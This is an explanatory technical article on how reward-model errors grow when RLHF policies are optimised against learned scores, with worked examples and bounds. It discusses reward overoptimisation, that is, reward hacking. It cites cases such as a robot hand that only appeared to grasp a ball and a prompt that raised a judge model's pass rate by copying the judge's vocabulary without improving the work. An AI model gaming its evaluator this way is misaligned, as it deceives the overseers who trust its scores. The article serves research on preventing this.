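# How Reward Model Errors Change Between Fixed Preference Data and a Policy's Own Responses

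## What does a reward model learn, and which responses is it tested on?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model toward qualities that people recognize more easily than they can define, such as helpfulness or good style. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, called the reward model, learns from their choices to give any response a numerical score. The language model then trains to produce responses that score well. The reward model stands in for the human judges, who could never rate all the responses that training generates.

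The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; latest version November 2026) describes RLHF as one part of a longer process called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers comes first. RLHF and related methods then train the model on style and other preferences that are hard to quantify, and a newer kind of reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. Reward models matter most for tasks where a program can't check the answers.

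A reward model learns from a fixed collection of responses and then scores the output of a language model that changes with every training step, so its errors may differ between the two. This concern predates RLHF for chatbots. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) listed it among the main obstacles to their research program and said they knew of no principled solution. They wrote that machine learning models typically predict well only on inputs like those they trained on, yet a reward model has to be accurate in situations the agent has never visited. They also reproduced an Atari experiment in which an agent trained from scratch against a frozen reward model, and the reward model's score climbed while the actual game score collapsed.

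### From a human choice to a score

A language model generates two responses to the prompt $x$, "Why do leaves change color in autumn?" Response A is three accurate sentences. Response B is longer, with headings and a mistake about chlorophyll. A labeler picks A, which adds a record to the dataset containing the prompt, the chosen response $y_w$ (A) and the rejected response $y_l$ (B). In reinforcement learning, a language model is called a *policy*, which is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The *data policy*, $\mu$, is the model or mixture of models that wrote the responses for comparison.

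For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Most of the responses came from models fine-tuned on human demonstrations, and some came from models already trained with reinforcement learning. Labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a single choice is weak evidence of which response is better.

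The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, is the usual way to handle that noise. It assumes that every response has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring A depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,A) - r^*(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A difference of 0 means an even split, a difference of 1 means 73% of choices go to A, and a difference of 3 means 95% do.

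The reward model $\hat r$ is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number for the prompt and response together. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula, which amounts to minimizing the loss

$$L(\hat r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ is the dataset. Suppose the untrained reward model gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 1.2. The formula then gives the labeler's actual choice a probability of 27%, and the loss on this pair is 1.31. Each training step raises A's score and lowers B's, with a force proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, here 0.73. Once the scores have changed places the loss is 0.31 and the force is down to 0.27. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly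 affect it.

With enough data and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when the difference between the scores of each pair of responses equals the log odds that people prefer the first to the second. If 73 of 100 people prefer A to B, the difference settles near $\log(73/27)$, or about 1. But the loss is an average over pairs sampled from the data policy $\mu$. Responses of a kind that $\mu$ never produces don't contribute to the loss, so their scores depend on how the network happens to generalize.

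### What comparisons cannot determine

Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 fit the labeler's choice exactly as well as scores of 101.2 and 100.2. Adding any function $f(x)$ of the prompt to the reward leaves every preference probability unchanged, because $f(x)$ cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Pairwise data therefore determine a reward only up to a constant for each prompt, so a response to a prompt about leaves that scores 3 is not necessarily better than a response to a prompt about taxes that scores 1.

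Developers pick the constant by convention. The InstructGPT team shifted its reward model so that human demonstrations scored 0 on average. The choice doesn't affect the final policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same best policy under the standard RLHF objective. Adding $f(x)$ shifts every policy's average score on that prompt by the same amount, so the policies' ranking doesn't change.

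An error should therefore count only if it differs between responses to the same prompt. A reward model that overrates every response to the autumn prompt by two points does no harm. One that overrates long responses with headings by two points, but scores short ones correctly, will rank B above A and steer the policy toward B.

### Training the policy against the score

Policy training starts from a *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model fine-tuned on demonstrations. The goal is a policy $\pi$ with a high average score that stays reasonably close to that starting point:

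$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. If a response has become ten times as probable as it was at the start, its log ratio is 2.3, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty lowers its reward by 0.23 points. As Lambert explains, the whole response counts as one action with one score, and the exchange ends after that response.

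The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The exponential shows how much a scoring error can matter. If the reward model overrates B by one point relative to A, then at $\beta = 0.5$ the odds of B against A come out 7.4 times too high. At $\beta = 0.1$ they come out about 22,000 times too high.

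One reason for the KL penalty, according to Rafailov and colleagues, is to keep the policy near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives the same reason. This reasoning holds only to the extent that the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ resembles the data policy $\mu$, because the penalty measures distance from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, while the reward model is trained on responses from $\mu$. When a developer buys or downloads comparisons of other models' responses, a policy can stay close to its reference and still produce text unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

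For language models the exact solution is out of reach, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Practical methods approximate it. *Policy gradient* methods sample responses from the current policy, score them, and adjust the weights to make responses above some baseline more likely and those below it less likely. Three of them recur in this literature, and they differ mainly in the baseline, as the publisher Manning outlines in its summary of Lambert's chapter on the subject:

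- PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network, the value function, to predict the expected score. It reuses each batch of responses for several updates and clips the change in probabilities so that no update moves the policy too far.
- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each with the average score of the others. With scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last response has a baseline of 2 and an advantage of 4.
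- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) also samples a group but subtracts the average of the whole group, here 3, and in its common form divides by the group's standard deviation. The last response's advantage is then about 1.6. It needs no value network.

*Best-of-n sampling* generates $n$ responses from the model and keeps the one with the highest reward model score, without changing the model's weights. This too moves the distribution of responses away from the reference policy, by a KL divergence that researchers conventionally compute as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$.

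*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, does without both the separate reward model and the sampling. Solving the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is the policy's *implicit reward*, $s_\pi(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which can therefore take the place of the score in the loss:

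$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\pi(x,y_w) - s_\pi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Ideally, the reference policy generates the response pairs. When the model that generated them is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen responses to bring it closer to that model.

### Two places to measure accuracy

Data are *on-policy* if the current version of the model in training generated them. Training is *offline* if it uses a fixed dataset without generating new responses. DPO in its original form is offline. PPO, RLOO and GRPO generate new responses during training, but PPO reuses each batch, typically for four passes, which makes it "slightly off-policy" according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

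RLHF with PPO is thus only partly on-policy. The current policy generates the responses, but the reward model that scores them was fitted offline to older responses. Some projects update the reward model. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers in practice repeat the cycle of feedback, reward modeling and policy training, or run the steps concurrently. Between updates, though, the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes.

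The standard test of a reward model is its ranking accuracy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it for a prompt $x$ and any distribution $P$ over pairs of responses:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{P}(\hat r) = \Pr_{(y,y')\sim P}\Big[\operatorname{sign}\big(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y')\big) = \operatorname{sign}\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big)\Big].$$

Accuracy is the share of pairs that the reward model puts in the right order. The constant for each prompt again has no effect, and a pair ranked correctly by a small margin counts as much as one ranked correctly by a large one.

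The choice of $P$ determines which accuracy is measured. Pairs from a fixed dataset give *offline accuracy*, which is what public benchmarks and held-out test sets report. Pairs sampled from the policy in training give *on-policy accuracy*. Policy gradient training depends on on-policy accuracy because, as Razin and colleagues observe, it applies the reward model only to the policy's own outputs on the training prompts. Response B may be in the test set, but after a thousand updates the policy may be writing longer, more elaborate responses that no human has judged. On-policy accuracy can also change during training, because the distribution of the policy's responses changes. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives the mismatch between the fixed data and the policy's responses a separate term in a bound on RLHF's error.

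### A model in the role of the truth

Measuring on-policy accuracy with human labelers would require new labels for every policy and every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labelers with a model. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the *gold reward* and treated its scores as ground truth. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs. They optimized policies against each proxy, with PPO or best-of-n, and tracked the gold score during optimization. This let them observe overoptimization, the stage at which the proxy's score still rises while the gold score falls.

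Most of the controlled evidence on reward model error uses some version of this design. Razin and colleagues used a public reward model, ArmoRM, as their gold reward. In the largest recent version, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed up to 300,000 comparisons. For testing, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

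A gold reward is inexpensive, and it can also help researchers separate a reward model's mistakes from noise in the labels. In one variant, Aouad and colleagues sampled labels using the Bradley-Terry formula, and 33.6% of them contradicted the gold ranking. A reward model that matched the gold ranking perfectly would therefore agree with only 66.4% of those labels. Nobody knows this ceiling for human data, so an offline accuracy of 70% might reflect a poor model or inconsistent labelers.

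A weakness of this experiment is that the "truth" is itself a model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. They cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball without grasping it. They also warn that reward models correlate with one another. Such an experiment cannot detect a mistake that the proxy and the gold model share.

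The gold model was also trained on a fixed set of comparisons, in Gao and colleagues' case mostly between responses from supervised models. When an optimized policy drifts into unusual text, the gold model is scoring unfamiliar responses too, but the experiment still treats its scores as correct. Gold reward studies are therefore good evidence that optimization makes a proxy's scores diverge from the gold model's, but weaker evidence about how far the proxy departs from human judgment. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues still listed a test with human preferences as future work.

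## Why does the error change when the policy writes the responses?

A reward model gives a response the same score no matter which policy wrote it. Its average error changes during policy training because the mix of responses changes, and the new mix may include more responses that it scores inaccurately. This could happen for three separate reasons. The reward model may be too simple to match people's preferences on all responses, so its best fit depends on which responses are in the dataset. The dataset may have too few labels for responses that the data policy rarely wrote. And optimization favors responses with high scores, including those whose scores are high by mistake.

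### An example with three types of response

Suppose the responses to a prompt fall into three types, A, B and C. B is the best, and C, which pads a poor answer with headings, is the worst. The reward model scores A and B correctly but overrates C by 0.8.

| Type | Probability under the data policy | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

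The mistake has little effect on offline accuracy. Among pairs of different types drawn from the data policy, 96% consist of an A and a B, and the reward model ranks these correctly. The other 4% include a C, and it ranks all of them incorrectly.

Suppose the data policy is also the reference policy and training reaches the exact optimum for $\beta = 0.1$. The formula for the optimal policy multiplies each probability by $\exp(\text{score}/0.1)$, which gives $0.60 \times 54.6 = 32.8$ for A, $0.39 \times 403.4 = 157.3$ for B and $0.01 \times 22{,}026 = 220.3$ for C. Dividing by the sum, 410.4, gives probabilities of 0.080 for A, 0.383 for B and 0.537 for C, so type C rises from 1% of responses to more than half.

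Accuracy on pairs of different types is now 11%. The mean score rose from 0.484 to 0.799, while the true reward fell from 0.476 to 0.369. If the reward model had scored C correctly, the same training would have raised the true reward to 0.565.

| Policy | Share of C | Accuracy | Mean score | True reward | KL from data policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data policy | 1% | 96% | 0.484 | 0.476 | 0 |
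| $\beta = 0.2$ | 11% | 66% | 0.579 | 0.492 | 0.27 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 54% | 11% | 0.799 | 0.369 | 1.97 |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 99% | under 0.1% | 0.995 | 0.205 | 4.48 |

A weak push ($\beta = 0.2$) still helps, because the policy gains more from writing B instead of A than it loses from the extra Cs. A stronger push leaves the policy worse than it started, even though the mean score keeps rising. This is overoptimization, and it comes from a single wrong score that didn't change.

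The example leaves open why the reward model overrates C.

### A model that cannot fit every response at once

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. For a reward model, the input is a prompt with two responses and the label is the choice between them. Changing the policy changes which pairs come up, but not how people choose between the responses in a given pair.

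Covariate shift causes lasting error only in a *misspecified* model, which has no parameter setting that reproduces the true preferences everywhere. For example, a reward model might have one parameter, $\theta$, and score a response as $\theta$ times its length in hundreds of words. The true reward is 0 for 100 words, 1 for 200 words and 0.5 for 300 words. The data policy writes responses of 100 and 200 words. When a pair contains both lengths, the log odds in favor of the longer response are 1, so training finds $\theta = 1$, which fits these pairs perfectly.

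After some policy training, the responses are 200 or 300 words long. The log odds in favor of the longer one and the best value of $\theta$ are both −0.5. The trained model, with $\theta = 1$, ranks every such pair wrong. More labels on the data policy's responses wouldn't help, since they would still give $\theta = 1$.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this reasoning to RLHF. Write $\ell(\theta)$ for the loss on one labeled pair. Ordinary training approaches

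$$\theta^{\circ} = \arg\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\ell(\theta)\big], \qquad \text{whereas the current policy needs} \qquad \theta^{*} = \arg\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\ell(\theta)\big].$$

The two are generally the same only while $\pi = \mu$, which typically holds only for the first policy update. After that, the reward model is an inconsistent estimate of the one needed to train the policy, meaning it would not converge to $\theta^*$ even with unlimited labeled responses from $\mu$. The direction of the policy updates is then generally inconsistent too.

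The underlying result is older than RLHF. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving Predictive Inference under Covariate Shift by Weighting the Log-Likelihood Function*, asked how to weight each observation when the inputs in the sample follow a different distribution from those in the population of interest. For a misspecified model and a large sample, the best weight is the probability of the input in the population divided by its probability in the sample. For a correctly specified model and a large sample, equal weights are best. With moderate samples the best choice lies somewhere in between. (The ratio is the *importance weight*, and retraining reward models with it is the subject of a later section.)

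A correctly specified model escapes because its true parameters are the best ones for each input separately. Take one pair, and let $p$ be the share of people who prefer the first response and $q$ the model's prediction. The expected loss on that pair is

$$-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q) \;=\; H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q),$$

where $H(p)$ is the unavoidable part, due to disagreement among people. The KL term is never negative and equals zero when $q = p$. The true parameters give $q = p$ for every pair, so no other parameters can do better on any pair, or on any weighted average of pairs. Tian's *Lecture 3* (2024) sets out this argument for covariate shift in general. Changing the policy changes only the weights in the average.

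The argument shows that no other parameters fit the data better than the true ones, but others might fit equally well. This gap matters for language models. If the length model had a second parameter that changed the slope beyond 200 words, it could represent the true reward exactly, but pairs of 100-word and 200-word responses would contain no information about that parameter. The argument's assumption of "unlimited data" therefore has to mean unlimited data on every kind of response that the policy will write.

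It is hard to tell how misspecified real reward models are. Ackermann and colleagues assume that their model generally cannot represent the human reward exactly. A network with billions of parameters can represent far more than a straight line, so the limits of the network may matter less than the limits of the Bradley-Terry formula. If people on the whole prefer one response to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, no set of scores fits those preferences, however large the network. The best-fitting scores then depend on how often each pair occurs, which depends on the policy.

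### When the labels shift too

Under covariate shift, the labeling rule doesn't depend on who wrote the responses. Ackermann and colleagues need this assumption for their weights because the probability that people prefer one response to the other must be the same in the numerator and the denominator to cancel.

New labelers, revised instructions or a switch from human to AI judges would break the assumption. Labelers' standards could also change, for instance if they grow stricter after reading hundreds of polished answers. The assumption can also fail when labelers have information that isn't in the reward model's input, such as whether the code in a response ran. If code from the new policy runs more often than similar-looking code from the old one, the reward model should make a different prediction for the same text. In all these cases, a perfect model of the old labels would be wrong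 about the new ones.

Persuasive falsehoods are a separate problem because the labelers are mistaken, as they were about the robot hand that only seemed to grasp the ball. These falsehoods fool labelers whichever policy wrote them, so the labeling rule hasn't changed and this is still covariate shift. Correcting for the shift would make the reward model reproduce the labelers' mistake more accurately.

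### Too few labels where the policy is going

A correctly specified model can still be wrong about C if the data contain few comparisons between C and other types of response. In the example, about 2% of random pairs from the data policy contain one C and one response of another type, so a dataset of 100 pairs would have about two. If the true rewards are Bradley-Terry rewards and C's score is the only unknown, the standard error of that score would be about 1.4, so an error of 0.8 would not be unusual.

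With 10,000 pairs, the standard error shrinks to about 0.14, so an error of 0.8 would be more than five standard errors and very unlikely to arise by chance. The more likely explanation would be misspecification, such as a network that learned from other prompts to reward headings and cannot treat this prompt differently. More labels of the same kind would fix the error in the small dataset but not in the large one.

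Theory puts a price on scarcity. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of correctly specified problems, the excess loss of ordinary training on the new distribution shrinks roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(I_T\, I_S^{-1}\big)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of labels. $I_S$ and $I_T$ are Fisher information matrices, which measure how much one observation from the original distribution (the source, S) or the new one (the target, T) reveals about each parameter. A parameter that the source data rarely involve but that matters often under the target makes the trace large. Take C's score as the only unknown again. A random pair from the policy trained at $\beta = 0.1$ carries about 25 times as much information about it as a random pair from the data policy. The developer would therefore need about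 25 times as many old labels as new ones for the same precision.

The paper also proves a matching lower bound, so no other method of learning from the source data does better by more than a constant factor. Importance weighting doesn't help, because reweighting can't add comparisons that are missing from the data. The result depends on whether the source data inform the parameters, and it does not require a finite upper limit on the importance weights. A model can learn about a response it has never seen if that response shares parameters with ones it has seen, which is why reward models can work on new text.

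Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, distinguish overoptimization from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does poorly on new examples of the same kind, and a held-out test set reveals this. Overoptimization is a counterfactual problem, because the policy chooses its own responses and the dataset cannot show how people would have judged responses it doesn't cover.

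### Selection for overrated responses

Misspecification and scarce labels explain why a reward model makes mistakes, but not why a policy's responses should be overrated more often than underrated. If the reward model had instead underrated C by 0.8, giving it a score of −0.6, training at $\beta = 0.1$ would have cut C's probability from 1% to about one in eight million, and the mistake would have done no harm. Overrating C by 0.8 raised its probability to 54%. So even if overrating and underrating are equally common in the data, most errors on the trained policy's responses are overratings. Underrating a good response does cause harm. If the reward model had scored A and C correctly but underrated B by 0.8, the same training would have all but eliminated B, and the true reward would have fallen from 0.476 to 0.400.

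Research on decisions has several names for this effect, including "post-decision surprise" (Harrison and March, 1984), the "optimizer's curse" (Smith and Winkler, 2006) and the "winner's curse". *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that it affects even models that are highly accurate on their training data, because optimization exploits whatever errors remain.

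*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives its size for a system that tests $K$ candidate changes to itself and keeps the one with the best measured result. The same arithmetic applies to $K$ responses and a reward model. If the errors average zero, the winner's score exceeds its true value by an average of

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences in quality, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal variables. Let quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, so that $h^2 = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1.41$. For ten responses $\kappa_{10}$ is 1.54. The winner then scores 2.18 above the average, of which 1.09 is real and 1.09 is error. The reward model is unbiased over the ten responses taken together and still overrates the one that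 gets chosen by a full standard deviation.

Accepting only measurements above a threshold has a similar effect. In the same paper's example, a change makes things worse by $e$, and the measurement noise has standard deviation $e$. If the system accepts the change only when the measurement is positive, the accepted measurements are too high by $1.53e$ on average.

In the example with ten responses, selection halves the benefit of optimization, but the winner is still better than average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out when this holds more generally. They write the score as true quality plus error. Suppose the two are independent, both have *light tails* (extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast), and quality has no upper limit. Then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. If the error has a heavy tail, some policies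 get arbitrarily high scores but are no better than the starting model. The highest scores then come almost entirely from extreme errors.

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, and so light-tailed. That is mildly reassuring, but they warn that error and quality are probably not independent. This matters in Type C, where the error is modest but belongs to the worst response, so every step the policy takes toward the error lowers quality.

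Selection can also increase the error when the policy produces no new kinds of responses. Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that distribution shift is only one source of growing error. An evaluator may already be badly wrong about responses that the starting model regularly produces, in which case optimization only has to make them more frequent. In one production system Wahi describes, an automatic prompt change raised the pass rate on a judge model's check of the system's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The prompt had picked up the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

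The three mechanisms tend to act together. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a straight-line model predicts the effect of a treatment. The model is accurate, stable and calibrated, the data come from randomized treatments, and the model is fitted and evaluated on separate samples. Yet the treatment it recommends produces none of the predicted gain. The line is badly wrong in a region with little data, and the treatment that looks best lies in that region. A held-out test set drawn from the same data does not reveal the problem, for the same reason that an offline accuracy of 96% did not reveal the problem with type C.

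### How large the error can become

A short derivation limits the damage from all three mechanisms at once. Let $e(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)$ be the reward model's error and $w(x,y) = \pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$ the importance weight, and assume for now that the prompts stay the same. An average over the policy's responses equals a weighted average over the data policy's responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,e(x,y) = \sum_y \mu(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,e(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[w\,e].$$

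(For several prompts, both sides also average over $x$.) The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares, so

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\big| \;\le\; \underbrace{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[w^2]}}_{C}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e^2]}.$$

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He) derives this bound and calls $C$ the *coverage coefficient*. The average of $w$ under $\mu$ is always 1, so $C^2 = 1 + \chi^2$, where $\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_\mu[(w-1)^2]$ is the chi-squared divergence between the policies. $C$ is 1 when the policies are identical and grows as the policy moves to responses that are rare in the data. Some papers leave out the square root. Huang and colleagues, for example, use $\mathbb{E}_\pi[w]$, which equals $C^2$.

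For the three types at $\beta = 0.1$, the weights are 0.13 for A, 0.98 for B and 53.7 for C. Their root mean square under the data policy is

$$C = \sqrt{0.60 \times 0.13^2 + 0.39 \times 0.98^2 + 0.01 \times 53.7^2} \approx 5.40.$$

The root mean squared error on the data is $\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.8^2} = 0.08$. The bound is therefore $5.40 \times 0.08 = 0.432$, and the actual average error under the policy is $0.537 \times 0.8 = 0.429$.

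The bound is so tight because training selects for high scores, which pushes the policy toward the worst case for Cauchy-Schwarz. The inequality becomes an equality when $w$ and $e$ are proportional, that is, when the policy has added the most weight where the score is most inflated. If the policy had changed for some unrelated reason, large weights and large errors would seldom coincide, and the bound would be far too loose.

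An error that is the same for every response to a prompt does no harm, so one can also subtract the average error on each prompt before applying the bound. The bound then limits how much the score's gain overstates the true gain. In the example, the limit is 0.423 and the actual overstatement is 0.421.

The coefficient alone doesn't determine how large the reward model's error is on a policy's responses. A policy that always writes B has a coefficient of 1.60 and a KL divergence of 0.94 from the data policy, and the error on its responses is zero. The policy trained at $\beta = 0.2$ is closer to the data policy by both measures, at 1.47 and 0.27, but the average error on its responses is 0.086. Wahi also argues, using a counterexample, that distance from the starting policy limits the error but cannot rank policies by their vulnerability.

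The bound has two further limits. Nobody can compute the error on the data directly, because comparisons don't provide the values of $r^*$. And $C$ is infinite if the policy can write something that the data policy never could. In principle, a language model gives every text some positive probability, which keeps $C$ finite, but sampling settings that exclude unlikely tokens remove that guarantee. Even a finite $C$ can be extremely large.

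### Prompts can shift as well as responses

The prompts in policy training often differ from those in the preference data. Tang and colleagues show that the overall coefficient $C$ is at most $C_{\text{prompt}} \times C_{\text{policy}}$. $C_{\text{prompt}}$ is the root mean square of the ratio of a prompt's probability in policy training to its probability in the preference data. $C_{\text{policy}}$ is the coefficient for responses at the prompt where that coefficient is largest.

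Suppose programming questions make up 10% of the labeled prompts but 50% of the prompts in policy training. The ratios are 5 for programming and 0.56 for everything else, so $C_{\text{prompt}} = \sqrt{0.1 \times 5^2 + 0.9 \times 0.56^2} \approx 1.67$. If the three types above describe the responses to every prompt, the overall coefficient is $1.67 \times 5.40 \approx 9.0$.

Suppose also that the reward model overrates C only on programming questions. With the original mix of prompts, the trained policy's average error would be 0.043. With the new mix it is 0.215, five times as much, although the policy answers each question as before. The bound is 0.228.

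Splitting the coefficient helps with diagnosis because the factors have different remedies. Collecting labels on a better mix of prompts reduces $C_{\text{prompt}}$, but reducing $C_{\text{policy}}$ requires labels on responses closer to those of the current policy.

### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

The bound depends on the average of the squared importance weights. The KL divergence, the usual penalty in RLHF, depends on the average of their logarithms, so even a very large weight adds little to it.

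Take a policy that copies the data policy 99% of the time and otherwise writes one particular response, to which the data policy gives a probability of $q = 10^{-20}$. For a mixture that puts a small probability $\alpha$ on one rare response, Kwa and colleagues give the approximation

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu) \approx \alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{q} = 0.01 \times \log 10^{18} \approx 0.41.$$

The KL divergence is about 0.40 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty subtracts 0.04 points of reward. The importance weight of that response is $10^{18}$, and the coverage coefficient is about $\alpha/\sqrt{q} = 10^8$. If a reward model overrated this response by 1,000 points, its root mean squared error on the data could still be 0.0000001, but the policy's average score would be 10 points too high.

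How much this matters depends on how wrong a score can be. If no error exceeds 1 point, a response that appears 1% of the time adds at most 0.01 to the average error, whatever its weight. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a general inequality, which implies that if no error exceeds $E$, the average error can change by at most $E\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. This limit is useful only for very small shifts, because it already equals $E$ when the KL divergence is half a nat. Most reward models also have no built-in maximum score, as Mroueh notes.

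Kwa and colleagues looked for such a loophole by searching for token sequences to which the 7-billion-parameter reward model gives unusually high scores. The best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03. Ordinary optimization raises the score far more per nat, so the KL penalty would have been effective against this exploit. The search covered one reward model and one method, and Kwa and colleagues expect that future rewards may have heavier tails.

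Best-of-n sampling doesn't have this weakness, because it can only choose among responses that the reference policy has actually produced. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give its exact probabilities. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a random response scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses have the same score, best-of-n returns $y$ with probability

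$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n .$$

The difference between $F(y)$ and $F^-(y)$ is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Factoring the right-hand side gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ times a sum of $n$ terms, each at most 1, so the importance weight relative to the reference policy never exceeds $n$.

With $n = 64$, best-of-$n$ has a KL divergence of at most 3.2 nats. Mroueh's bound on the chi-squared divergence, $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, gives a coverage coefficient of at most $n/\sqrt{2n-1} \approx 5.7$. Best-of-3 has a KL divergence of up to 0.43 nats, about the same as the policy with the $10^{-20}$ response, but its largest possible weight is 3 instead of $10^{18}$. These guarantees apply to the reward model's errors only if the reference policy also wrote the training data.

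Beirami and colleagues also show that the conventional formula for the KL divergence, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when each response is so improbable that the sample is unlikely to contain duplicates. If A, B and C were single responses, best-of-64 would return C 47% of the time, and the KL divergence would be 1.99, compared with 3.2 from the formula. The true reward would fall to 0.410. Bounded weights limit the damage from an overrated response, but 64 draws will often include one with a probability of 1%.

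### What exponential tilting does to a learned reward

RLHF's target policy reweights the reference policy by $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$, so its importance weights are bounded if the scores are. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) shows that the chi-squared divergence is then at most a constant times the KL divergence. However, the constant depends on the largest possible importance weight, which the paper bounds by $e^{2R/\beta}$ for rewards of size up to $R$. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that bound is almost 500 million, so the guarantee is of little practical use.

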